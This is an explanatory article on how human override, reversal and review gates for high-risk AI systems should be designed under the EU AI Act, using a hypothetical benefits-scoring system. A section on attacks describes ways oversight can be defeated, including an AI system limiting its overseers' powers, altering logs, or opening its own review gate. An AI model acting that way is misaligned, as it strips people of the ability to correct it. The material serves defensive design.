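# Overriding and Reversing AI Outputs: What the Legal Requirement Means for System Design

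## What the law requires overseers to be able to do

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, meaning systems that pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. These typically include hiring tools, credit scoring, some medical devices and systems used for welfare decisions. Among other things, Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can reject an output before or after it takes effect. A manager's general assurance that staff may use their own judgement is no substitute for building this ability into the system.

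### One application out of 10,000

A hypothetical welfare agency receives 10,000 benefit applications a month, about 500 each working day. An AI system scores every application from 0 to 100 for how likely the applicant is to qualify, and recommends granting those that score 50 or above and rejecting the rest. On Monday it gives one application a 31 and recommends rejecting it. On Wednesday an officer opens the file, sees that the system counted a one-off insurance payout as monthly income, and wants to refuse the recommendation.

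The output is whatever the system returns, in this case the 31 and the word "reject". The decision is what the officer chooses to do about the application on the agency's behalf. The effect is what happens as a result. A letter goes out on Friday, no money arrives on the first of the month, and the rent goes unpaid. On Wednesday the officer can still refuse the output with almost no trouble. Three weeks later she has to deal with a landlord over the unpaid rent.

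But an AI output can affect an applicant before anyone makes a decision. If the agency's software sorts the queue by score, the score of 31 sent this application to the bottom on Monday, and the applicant has already lost two days. Fraud flags work in the same way. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a tool that only marks benefit claims for a case handler to investigate as high-risk, because the mark determines who faces extra scrutiny, delay or suspension. An agency whose only human check is at the final decision will miss these earlier effects.

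The provider is the company that developed the system and put it on the market. The deployer is the agency, which uses the system under its own authority. The overseer is the officer, whom the agency has assigned to oversee the system. The refusal path is the whole route by which her refusal prevents or undoes an effect, from the button on her screen to the bank transfer. Refusal here means the officer's refusal of the system's output, not of the benefit, so in this case it leads to a grant. A system that withholds a substantive answer on its own is abstaining. Whether the Act ever requires a system to abstain is a separate dispute, which depends largely on recital 73.

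### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Under paragraph 1, people must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while the systems are in use, so testing before launch cannot replace oversight. Providers must design and develop the systems, including their interface tools, to make this possible.

Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether from intended use or from misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee. The paragraph singles out risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Accuracy is one of those requirements, so oversight exists for the errors that remain once a provider has met it, such as the misread insurance payout. This counters an argument vendors are likely to make,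 that a sufficiently accurate system hardly needs an override.

Paragraph 3 divides the work between provider and deployer, and paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do. There are five abilities:

- (a) to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated output;
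- (c) to interpret the output correctly;
- (d) to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
- (e) to intervene in the system's operation, or to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Points (d) and (e) cover refusal itself, but it depends on the other points. An officer who does not know that the system treats lump sums as income has no reason to use the override, however well the provider built it. For remote biometric identification, paragraph 5 also generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

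Two qualifiers soften these requirements. The overseer must have the five abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", a phrase that applies to the whole list. The second qualifier, "when technically feasible", appears only in paragraph 3 and applies to the measures that a provider builds into the system. If a provider shows that it could not build in some control, that does not show that the overseer can do without the ability. The natural reading is that the provider must then look for a measure that the deployer can carry out.

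How much a provider can leave out under "appropriate and proportionate" is less clear, and the word "or" in point (d) adds to the doubt. The overseer decides "in any particular situation", which suggests that she chooses whether to disregard, override or reverse an output, and that the provider may not make that choice for her in advance. A provider could still argue that the three are alternatives, so that a system complies if the overseer can ignore its outputs, even if nobody can undo one once it has gone through. That argument is weak, but some effects really are irreversible. If a system ranks emergency calls and an ambulance goes to the wrong house, the lost minutes can't be recovered, so no provider could meet a flat duty to make every output reversible. The duty therefore probably depends on whether the output's effects can be reversed. A benefit payment can still be made late, so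 it is hard to see what would excuse the provider of a benefits system from supporting all three.

### Five ways of refusing

The Act does not define any of the verbs in point (d). The working definitions below are chosen to match things a designer has to build or an agency has to organise.

| Act | What the overseer does | The application that scored 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Decides the case without using the output | The officer works from the papers alone. She may still end up rejecting. |
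| Override | Puts her own decision in place of the output before it takes effect | On Wednesday she enters "grant" over "reject". No rejection letter goes out. |
| Reverse | Undoes the output, or its consequences, after it has taken effect | The letter went out on Friday. She withdraws it and the agency pays the arrears. |
| Decline to use | Keeps the system out of the case | The system produces no score, and a colleague assesses the claim by hand. |
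| Stop | Interrupts the system as a whole | Scoring ceases for every applicant until someone fixes the income error. |

The acts do not substitute for one another. Stopping the system on Wednesday does not help people who were sent rejection letters the week before. If an officer overrides one recommendation, other applicants whose insurance payouts the system has misread are still affected, and their cases may be with a different officer.

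Each act also has different practical requirements. To disregard an output, an officer needs the underlying file and enough time to read it, because otherwise she has only the score to go on. To override an output, she needs a point in the process where it is held for her decision. Reversal requires a record of what the output set in motion, and often a compensating action, meaning a new step that offsets an effect nobody can simply erase, such as a payment towards the late fees on the rent. Declining to use the system requires a fallback procedure for doing the work without it. Stopping the system requires a safe state, the condition in which the halted system causes no unacceptable harm. For a welfare agency, that state is not obvious, because if payments halt along with scoring, 10,000 households a month may be harmed.

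The difference between overriding and reversing depends on the system's architecture, not on how much time has passed. If an agency sorts its queue by score, an officer who corrects a score two days later overrides the recommendation and also tries to reverse the delay it has already caused. A provider who wants to describe its override honestly has to say which effects begin before the officer can use it.

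### The provider builds, the deployer authorises

Under Article 14(3), the provider can build oversight measures into the system, leave them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider must identify all of them before the system goes on the market or into service. For example, the agency may carry out a second review of all rejections, but the provider must already have identified that review as necessary.

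Article 26 sets out the deployer's oversight duties. The central one, given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The 2026 amendments did not change this wording, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use, but they may organise their own staff and resources when implementing the oversight measures.

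The Act requires overseers to have "authority" but does not specify what they must have authority to do. Since they must be able to do the things listed in Article 14(4), the sensible reading is that they need authority to do those things, including approving an application that the system recommended rejecting. Suppose the provider supplies a working override field, but the agency's handbook requires a team leader's signature for every override, and the team leader has a target for keeping overrides down. The provider has probably done its part, but the agency's officer lacks the authority to override. The reverse can happen just as easily if the agency gives its officers full discretion but the software sends each rejection to the payment system as soon as it computes a score. Officers can override rejections only if the provider and the agency both make it possible.

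Support raises a similar problem, because an officer who has to close 60 files by the evening has little practical authority. The Act does not specify how much time an officer should have for each case.

Article 26(5) requires the deployer, as an organisation, to suspend use of a system if it has reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. It must also tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. If the income error turns out to affect every applicant who ever received an insurance payout, it is no longer enough for individual officers to override the cases they notice, and the agency may have to stop using the system. It can stop only if somebody still knows how to process 500 applications a day without it.

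### A human in the process does not change the class

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. Human involvement does not change that purpose, so an agency cannot avoid these duties by arguing that the system only recommends and the officer decides. Human oversight is a requirement that a high-risk system must meet, and it has no effect on the classification.

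The draft's examples clearly cover the invented agency's system. Point 5(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Commission gives the example of a system that analyses unemployment benefit claims and makes a recommendation to a case handler, and it classifies that system as high-risk.

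Article 6(3) exempts systems that fall under an Annex III use but pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Human involvement can help a provider show that a task is of this kind, but adding a requirement for human review is not enough on its own to obtain the exemption. The exemption is also unavailable to any system that profiles people, which a tool that scores individual claimants will normally do.

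In the Commission's examples, a chatbot that tells a case handler an applicant's age is exempt, provided the handler reviews the information. A chatbot that answers legal questions about whether that applicant qualifies is high-risk, even though the same handler makes the final decision in both cases. Summaries of medical reports can also be exempt, provided the handler reviews the relevant information in the reports. The test seems to be how much the output shapes the judgement. That fits what the Commission writes about formal oversight elsewhere in the draft, where one employment example describes a ride-hailing platform on which human oversight formally exists, but the algorithm sets drivers' pay in practice and appeals rarely change anything.

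The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a page on the Commission's AI Act service desk, presents them as awaiting formal adoption. Adoption would not make them binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines also cover only classification. The Commission promises further guidelines on how to comply with the requirements themselves, and those are the likely place for an official view on what "override" means.

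### When the duties start

Under the original Act, these rules would have applied to Annex III systems, including the benefits system, from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety legislation already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts, the rules now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), so the new dates apply to both Article 14 and Article 26.

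There has been no sign of a further delay. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm note dated 3 December 2026, gives the same two dates. Legislators chose not to make those dates depend on when technical standards are ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to plan on another extension.

A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the European Commission, systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event. An agency that installs its scoring system in 2026 and does not significantly change its design could therefore run it for almost four years before Article 14 applied.

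### The standard that is supposed to fill in the detail

Article 14 does not set response times, specify an interface or provide a test for whether an override works. In EU product law, harmonised standards normally supply that detail. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirement. According to the European Parliament research note *AI Act* (2025, since updated), the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, and they missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025.

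The draft standard for human oversight is prEN 18229-3:2026. According to its public abstract, in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it covers all sectors and is aimed mainly at organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The German standards institute DIN released the English version on 7 August 2026, with comments open until 7 October. DIN sells the text from €105.20 and provides the table of contents for free.

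The table of contents of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists a clause 5.7 on functional requirements for "designated person intervention functions", with subclauses on Disregard (5.7.2), Override (5.7.3), Reverse (5.7.4) and Safe state transition (5.7.5). The Act puts disregard, override and reverse in a single line. The drafters gave each a separate subclause, which counts somewhat against reading the Act as requiring only one of them. Declining to use the system has no subclause. The four subclauses take up about two of the document's 29 pages. The titles "Reaction timeframe", "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" and "Overload and conflict" point to matters that Article 14 does not detail. Another title is "Testing for automation bias", which Article 14 mentions without saying how to test for it. The titles alone do not show what a provider would have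 to do under any of these provisions.

On 21 October 2026, two weeks after the comment period closed, the European Parliament note listed one harmonised standard as published, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, and the others as still under development. For now, a provider designing an override for December 2027 is working from the text of Article 14 alone.

An international counterpart, ISO/IEC 42105, offers guidance on human oversight of AI systems. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists it as a draft, with comments due by 16 February 2026. Publication alone would do little to help a provider under the AI Act, because only a harmonised European standard brings the presumption of conformity.

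### Who else requires authority to change the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 22 does not mention authority to change the decision, but European data-protection regulators' guidelines on automated decision-making require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to do so.

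Real human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it does not change a system's high-risk status under the AI Act. Article 22 therefore gives organisations a reason to overstate how much humans are involved. The Court of Justice limited this way of avoiding Article 22 in its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if whoever receives the score draws strongly on it. The welfare agency's score of 31 may therefore count in law as a decision even though the officer signs the letter.

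The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. It treats a decision as solely automated when there is no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify in regulations what does and does not count as such involvement. People subject to significant decisions that are solely automated can obtain human intervention and contest them. The Act does not expressly require that the human be able to change the decision, but involvement without that power probably could not be meaningful. The EU's Platform Work Directive has its own rules on human review and correction of decisions affecting people who work through online platforms.

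California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology are the most explicit. They count a human as involved only if that person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. Businesses already using the technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. The regulations don't bind public bodies, so a Californian welfare office would fall outside them. Still, a European agency interpreting "authority" in Article 26(2) could reasonably borrow the last condition and ask whether the officer can turn a 31 into a grant without anyone's permission.

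## The review gate between output and action

The officer who opens the file on Wednesday can grant the application despite its score of 31 only if the agency has not yet acted on the recommendation. That depends on where the agency has placed its review gate, the point an output cannot pass until a person, or a rule set by a person, releases it.

### Before the effect, during a delay or afterwards

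An officer can refuse an output at one of three points. The agency can hold every output until an officer releases it. It can set a deadline, say 48 hours, and let the output take effect unless an officer vetoes it in time. Or it can let the output take effect at once and have officers check it later.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call an approval requirement a gate, where the process stops until somebody acts, and a veto window a switch, where the process continues unless a person diverts it. They see a difference in kind, whereas an influential scale of automation levels from 2000 puts the two side by side, at levels 5 and 6, as if the second were just slightly more automated. For a designer, Baum and Laux are right, because when the reviewing officer is off sick, a decision waits at a gate but takes effect unreviewed at a switch. The distinction doesn't depend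 on the length of the wait. If officers check rejections once a week and no letter goes out before the check, they are still acting before the decision takes effect.

This example uses invented numbers to compare the drawbacks of each placement. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 monthly recommendations are wrong, a review takes 12 minutes, and officers who cannot review everything pick cases at random. Suppose also, optimistically, that officers notice every error in the files they review.

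| Where the refusal acts | Cases reviewed | Labour | Who waits | Wrong outputs that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the effect | 10,000 | 2,000 hours | Every applicant, until an officer is free | None |
| During a 48-hour delay | 2,000 | 400 hours | Every applicant, for 48 hours | 320 |
| After the effect | 2,000 | 400 hours | Nobody | 400, of which officers later correct 80 |

Reviewing every recommendation before it takes effect stops all the errors, but the 9,600 applicants whose recommendations were correct have to wait too. Reviewing afterwards is the fastest option for them, but the worst for the 400 whose recommendations were wrong. The 80 whose errors are found have already received a letter or missed a payment, and undoing that usually takes an officer longer than 12 minutes.

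The agency could also hold 2,000 cases and release the other 8,000 under a rule. That takes the same 400 hours as the veto window and lets through the same 320 errors, without making the 8,000 wait. The bigger difference is that when officers fall behind, held cases wait at the gate, whereas cases under a veto window go through unread.

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), prefers the gate. Its guide to Article 14 covers the freedom to disregard, override or reverse outputs in a short passage (section 4.1.4.4). The passage treats this freedom as a matter of human autonomy and names one measure, choosing how far people are "in" or "on" the loop. A person in the loop validates each action before it takes effect, while a person on the loop can reverse an action after the system has taken it by itself. AESIA usually recommends keeping people in the loop for high-risk systems, even at high volume,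 and advises against on-the-loop oversight because harm to fundamental rights can be hard to reverse. The guide does not offer a veto window as a middle option.

One of the guide's two worked examples is a system that proposes amounts of aid for families, where a public official has to validate each proposal against the family's economic and social circumstances. At the invented agency, officials would have to review all 10,000 cases, which would take 2,000 hours a month. Under the guide, the deployer chooses the level of autonomy, and the provider has to build the mechanisms that each level needs. This matters for procurement because an agency that buys a system with only an automatic mode can't choose a lower level of autonomy. The guide isn't binding, and AESIA plans to update it for the Digital Omnibus.

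Baum and Laux would not count the official in that example as an overseer merely because her approval is required. On their account, an overseer stands outside the process, ready to step in, whereas someone who has to click "approve" 40 times a day is part of the process. They allow one person to hold both roles but warn of conflicts of interest and automation bias. Their remedy is to add a second layer, someone who handles no files and watches the pattern of decisions. This seems a good reason to add that person but not to remove the gate, because someone watching for patterns will find the income error only after some households have lost money they needed for rent.

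### The states of one application

A gate is easiest to specify as a state machine, which lists the conditions a case can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Six states are enough for a benefit application. The third column matters most.

| From | To | Who may trigger it | The application that scored 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Proposed | The AI system | The system sends the 31 and "reject" to the gate. No other software can read them. |
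| Proposed | Held | The gate software, under the agency's rule | The rule holds every rejection, so this one waits for an officer. |
| Proposed | Released | The gate software, under the agency's rule | Closed to this application. A clear recommendation to grant might pass this way. |
| Held | Released | The officer | She agrees, and the rejection letter goes out. |
| Held | Replaced | The officer | She enters "grant" over "reject". |
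| Held | Disregarded | The officer | She sets the score aside and decides from the papers. |
| Held | Expired | The clock | Nobody has decided the case by the deadline. |
| Expired | Held | A team leader, or the gate software under the agency's rule | The case goes to a second officer with a new deadline. |

The AI system triggers only the first transition. If it could also move a case from proposed to released, for instance by attaching a high confidence value that the gate accepts automatically, the gate would depend on the system it is supposed to check. The agency may decide to let grants with high confidence values pass, but it has to set that rule itself, and a person has to be able to change it.

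The payment system receives the officer's decision whether the output is replaced or disregarded. The two categories are separate because an officer who disregards the score may still reject the application, and recording her case as "released" would count her independent judgement as agreement with the system.

The table has no transition out of the "released" state because changing a decision after the letter has been sent is a reversal. It also has no transition for new evidence. If the applicant sends in a bank statement and the system scores the case again, the result is a new output that starts at "proposed". Each approval must apply to one particular output. Otherwise, the agency could use an officer's approval of an earlier recommendation to carry out a later one that the officer never approved.

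### What happens when nobody answers

Expired is the state designers are most likely to forget, and a mistake there can make the review gate ineffective. Suppose the software releases any recommendation that nobody has dealt with in five days. It is then treating silence as consent, and the agency has a veto window, even if it calls it a gate. Under Baum and Laux's definitions, a person is in the loop only if no output can take effect without her. If a rejection goes out because five days have passed, no human took part in it, and the agency would struggle to show that the decision wasn't based solely on automated processing under Article 22 of the GDPR.

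Holding the case instead may be less cautious for the household than it looks. The household receives no money while the application is held, just as if it had expired or been rejected, and it has no rejection letter to appeal against.

*AllotNet* (2026), a design for allocating humanitarian aid, adopts a one-sided rule. The system may build a queue for human review, but it may not reject anyone on its own. This is a sensible default for adverse outputs, but it is incomplete because it covers only explicit rejections. If the queue never empties, a household that the system ranks last gets nothing, even though nobody rejected it. A one-sided rule therefore needs a deadline by which a person must reach the bottom of the queue.

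An agency can choose its expiry rule by comparing two harms. Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, W the harm if a wrong output takes effect, and D the harm of further delay. Releasing the output on expiry does less expected harm when p × W is smaller than D. Suppose a wrong grant costs the agency €600, 4% of grants are wrong, and a household that waits another fortnight pays €40 in late fees. Releasing the grant costs €24 on average and waiting costs €40, so an expired grant should go through. An expired rejection should not go through, because a wrongly rejected household loses the €600 itself, while a correctly rejected one usually loses little by hearing later.

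However, p should be the error rate among held cases, which is probably higher than the overall 4% because cases are often held for looking doubtful. If p is 10%, the expected cost of releasing a grant rises to €60, which reverses the conclusion.

The deadline should fall while the effect can still be prevented or at least reversed. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), an architecture for governing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks through software tools), ties the time allowed for a human response to how long the action can still be undone. When no reviewer is free, the design blocks the action by default. Besanson reasons that a gate that lets actions through whenever reviewers are busy soon stops nothing. Blocking a purchase order mostly delays it, but blocking a benefits decision can lead to someone losing a tenancy. The better rule for a benefits agency is to pass the expired case to a second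 named officer and, where national law allows, start a provisional payment while the case waits.

### What makes a gate binding

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that a regulator mostly sees procedure, such as an agency assigning and training a reviewer. Neither step shows whether the reviewer's refusal stops anything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) offers a better criterion. An effective gate connects the review decision to a point of enforcement, so that rejecting or changing an output alters what can happen next. Without that connection, an approval step may only record that someone clicked. The book suggests tracing one proposed action through approval and dispatch to the lasting change it makes, and reports that its author's own approval queue failed this audit.

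The connection holds if three conditions are met. First, every route from the model to an effect must pass through the gate. In an agency, the score may feed not only the payment system but also the program that sorts the queue, the letter generator, the fraud team's dashboard and a nightly export set up years ago. Besanson borrows an idea from computer security called the reference monitor, a small tamper-proof component that every request has to pass through. In the agency's case, the AI system would have no login to the payment system, and the payment system would refuse any instruction without a release from the gate. This is much stronger than a policy telling staff not to use unreviewed scores.

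In his simulation of an invented procurement task, run with 50 random seeds, the architecture let through no violations of its hard limits as long as the checks were exact. When he added errors to the checks, violations rose with their error rate rather than with the number of chances to break a rule. He makes no claim about real deployments, but the pattern is what one would expect. If the agency's gate misses one output in 1,000, about ten a month pass unreviewed, however careful the officers are.

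The second condition is that later software uses the human decision, not the raw score. Suppose the officer grants the application, but six months later a renewal program looks up the old score of 31, which she overrode, and flags the household for investigation. To prevent this, a case record needs one field for the decision in force, which every later program uses, with the original score kept in a restricted log.

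Third, the officer must be able to refuse without anyone else's permission. Software can prevent this as effectively as a rule requiring a team leader's signature, for example by limiting her to a menu of permitted reasons. If the menu offers "identity error" and "missing document" but nothing about one-off insurance payouts, she can't change the score even when she sees that such a payout has made it wrong. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a checklist for conformity with the AI Act, includes the question of whether overseers can override or adjust outputs beyond predefined exceptional cases. A free-text field for reasons and an unrestricted decision field would be enough to answer yes.

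The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions but create no duties, support the first condition most directly. Recital 73, on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Recital 73*, calls for built-in constraints, where appropriate, that the system cannot override, and for a system that responds to its human operator. A gate that the AI system can open itself would provide neither.

### Failures and attacks

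Most failures of an override channel happen without an attacker. A gate fails open when one of its own parts breaks and it stops enforcing. For example, the rules service that decides which cases to hold might go down at night. If the program calling it treats no answer as "nothing to hold", the agency could send several hundred letters by morning without holding any for review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends deliberately removing a gate's dependencies to see what it does, and doing so in a contained environment because the test itself may open the gate.

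An officer's override can also fail without her noticing. She may have the file open at 16:58 but save "grant" at 17:03, after the letter batch has run at 17:00. She may save it in time, but a nightly rescoring job then overwrites it with "reject". Or the save may fail without an error message. A designer can prevent all three problems by locking a case while someone is reviewing it, barring the scoring job from writing to the decision field, and showing the officer a confirmation from the payment system rather than from her own screen.

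The book also distinguishes mechanical gates from attentional ones. A mechanical gate blocks an action until some condition holds, such as a valid signature. An attentional gate relies on someone noticing. They need different repairs, since better training won't fix a rules service that fails open, and a tired officer can still release everything in front of her even if the lock is tamper-proof.

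The review gate can also be attacked deliberately. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), several of them from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, treat human oversight as an IT application and identify what an attacker would target, including the overseers' login credentials, the availability of the oversight software, and the power to intervene. An attacker with an officer's login can grant claims to people who don't exist. An attacker who takes the review screen offline disables the overrides without touching the AI system, and if the agency releases expired cases automatically, they go out without review. Attackers can also bribe or threaten overseers, or impersonate their superiors. The AI system can itself become a threat if it has enough access to limit the overseer's powers or alter the logs.

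The recommended defences are mostly ordinary: monitoring for intrusions, encrypted connections, staff training, and teams that attack the system on the agency's behalf to find its weaknesses. The overseer should also have higher privileges than the AI system.

Preventing fraud can conflict with the third condition above. An officer who can overturn a recommended rejection on her own authority can do it for a relative. Requiring a second signature on every override makes refusing the system's output harder than accepting it. Checking a random sample of decisions afterwards is a better control, provided that it covers accepted recommendations as well as overrides, because a corrupt officer can also let a false rejection stand. Where sums are large enough to justify two signatures, the agency should require them for all decisions of that size, whatever the system recommended.

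### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) sets the strictest gate in the Act. It applies to remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a database. Under the European Commission's text, the deployer may not act or make a decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

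The match stays held after the first confirmation and moves to released only after the second. Either person can block it by withholding confirmation, and the system cannot release it just because time has passed. Paragraph 5 does not require two people to agree before the deployer drops a match, so rejecting a match is easier than acting on it. For other high-risk systems, including the one that scores benefit claims, Article 14(4) lets the designer decide how easy each should be.

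Recital 73 relaxes the requirement in practice. The two people may come from one organisation or from several, and one of them may be the person operating the system. It may be enough for the system to log their separate verifications automatically. Under the recital, the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay.

The value of a second check depends largely on whether the two people verify the match "separately". If each verifier misses 10% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same one 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If the second verifier sees the first one's approval and goes along with it, the figure stays close to 10%. The log would contain two entries in either case. The software should hide the first answer until the second person has given hers, and it would help to show the candidate image without the system's confidence value.

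The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refused entry, so the Act's strictest review gate may be missing where people need it most.

No similar rule covers benefits. An agency that chose to have two officers separately review each of its 2,000 held cases would need 800 hours a month instead of 400.

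### How many reviewers, and how long a wait

Reviewing 2,000 cases at 12 minutes each takes 400 hours, and reviewing all 10,000 takes 2,000 hours. An officer who works 20 eight-hour days a month has 160 hours, so the agency seems to need 2.5 officers for the first plan and 12.5 for the second.

Those numbers are too low because they leave no slack. Files arrive unevenly and some take far longer than others, so a reviewer with no spare time never catches up after falling behind. The standard model of this is the M/M/1 queue, which assumes one reviewer, files that arrive at random, and review times that vary widely around their average. If ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, the mean wait before a review starts is ρ/(1−ρ) times the average review time. For a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time and takes 12 minutes per review on average, the mean wait is 0.8/0.2 × 12 = 48 minutes.

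In the same model, the share of cases that wait longer than time t is ρ × e^(−(1−ρ)t/s), where s is the average review time. The last column below shows the share that wait longer than two hours.

| Share of time busy | Cases a month | Mean wait | Cases that wait more than two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 12 minutes | 0.3% |
| 80% | 640 | 48 minutes | 11% |
| 90% | 720 | 108 minutes | 33% |
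| 95% | 760 | 228 minutes | 58% |

Going from 80% to 95% gives the officer 120 more cases a month, about a fifth more work, but makes the average wait nearly five times as long. If outputs take effect after two working hours and she takes cases in order, then at 95% more than half have already taken effect when she opens the file (last column). The agency could still truthfully say that an officer looks at every output. No staffing level would make a veto window work for systems that act within seconds.

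A four-hour wait hardly matters to a benefit applicant who expects an answer in three weeks. The agency should worry about full load, because at 100% the formula has no finite answer and the queue grows without limit. Besanson's model, which includes several reviewers at once, has the same instability. If 2,000 held cases arrive each month and the officers can review only 1,900, then 1,200 households are waiting after a year. If expired cases go through automatically, no backlog appears, but about 100 unreviewed outputs take effect every month without anyone having chosen which ones. Officers could also clear the queue by cutting each review from 12 minutes to 11.4. A cut that small seems harmless, but a further cut next year would seem harmless too.

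Cases wait much less when officers share a queue. If four officers have separate queues and are each busy 80% of the time, cases wait an average of 48 minutes. If the same four share one queue, the standard formula for several reviewers gives an average wait of about 9 minutes, rising to about 53 minutes when the officers are busy 95% of the time. Planning for 80%, the agency needs four officers to review 2,000 cases (400 hours divided by 128 hours per officer is 3.1) and 16 to review every case.

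None of these waits hold if the cases arrive together. An agency that scores its applications overnight and holds a fifth of them gives four officers 100 files at 8 a.m. They finish in five hours, less than two-thirds of the working day. At that workload, the random-arrival formula would predict a mean wait of under three minutes, but the actual mean is 144 minutes. Scoring applications as they come in would remove most of that wait without hiring anyone.

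Most agencies will hold only some of their cases for review, because holding all of them would take 16 officers instead of four. The number of errors that remain then depends on which cases they hold. The figure of 320 in the first table is based on choosing cases at random. If a system can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong, the same four officers can catch more errors.

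## How a system can decline to give an answer

Officers who pick 2,000 files at random out of 10,000 will spend most of their time on files the AI system got right. The system can help them choose which files to review by declining to answer when its answer would be unreliable.

The agency's system can't do this yet, because it attaches "grant" or "reject" to every application. An application that scores 49 and one that scores 2 both come back as "reject". If the scores are accurate percentages, the first applicant has a 49% chance of qualifying and the second a 2% chance. The first recommendation is little better than a coin toss, but software that receives only the label will handle both the same way.

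Abstention gives the system a third possible output. In a benefits agency, somebody must decide every application, so the system has to abstain by deferral, which means handing the case to a named person or queue.

### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons for a system to abstain. A case may be ambiguous, meaning that similar cases in the training data had different outcomes, or it may be novel, with nothing much like it in the training data.

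Suppose the agency's form has a single box for income. Some past applicants who entered €2,400 earned it every month and did not qualify. Others had received it as a one-off payment and did qualify. Nothing on the form distinguishes the two groups, so collecting more forms wouldn't help, but adding a second box would. Ambiguity can also arise because the model is too simple, for example if it separates grants from rejections with a straight line when the real boundary is curved.

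Novel cases arise because no training set covers every situation, sensors break, people craft inputs to mislead the system, and the population changes. At the agency, a novel case might be an applicant with a new type of residence permit, or an applicant whose income someone entered with two extra zeros.

The highest probability that a classifier gives to any label is a reasonable measure of ambiguity, but it can fail to show that a case is unfamiliar. The model divides 100% between "grant" and "reject" even when an application resembles nothing in its training data. If it has learned that lower incomes mean higher scores, it may give a score of 99 to a self-employed applicant who reports a loss of €40,000, although no past applicant reported a loss. To detect such cases, the agency needs a separate test that compares each application with the training data.

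Hendrickx and colleagues describe three places where a designer can put the decision to abstain.

| Design | How it works | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter before the model | Passes on only cases that resemble the training data | Works with any existing model, and makes it clear why a case went to an officer | Cannot use the model's own uncertainty, so it mostly catches novelty |
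| Check on the model's output | Looks at the model's confidence after it has scored the case | Catches ambiguity, and also works with an existing model | Is only as good as the confidence value |
| Part of the model | The model learns "abstain" as one of its outputs | Training can improve answers and abstentions together | Takes more knowledge of the model, and sometimes a new training method |

An agency that buys a finished product can most easily combine the filter with the output check.

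The agency's other software also has to handle the abstention correctly. If the system leaves the score blank, one program may read the blank as 0 and recommend rejection, and another may sort the application to the bottom of the queue. Returning an explicit status, "no recommendation", with a reason and the name of the queue is safer. The review gate then holds the case until an officer decides it. The reason also helps the officer, since an unfamiliar case may contain a typing error, while an ambiguous one probably needs a fact that the form didn't ask for.

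### When a review costs less than a likely error

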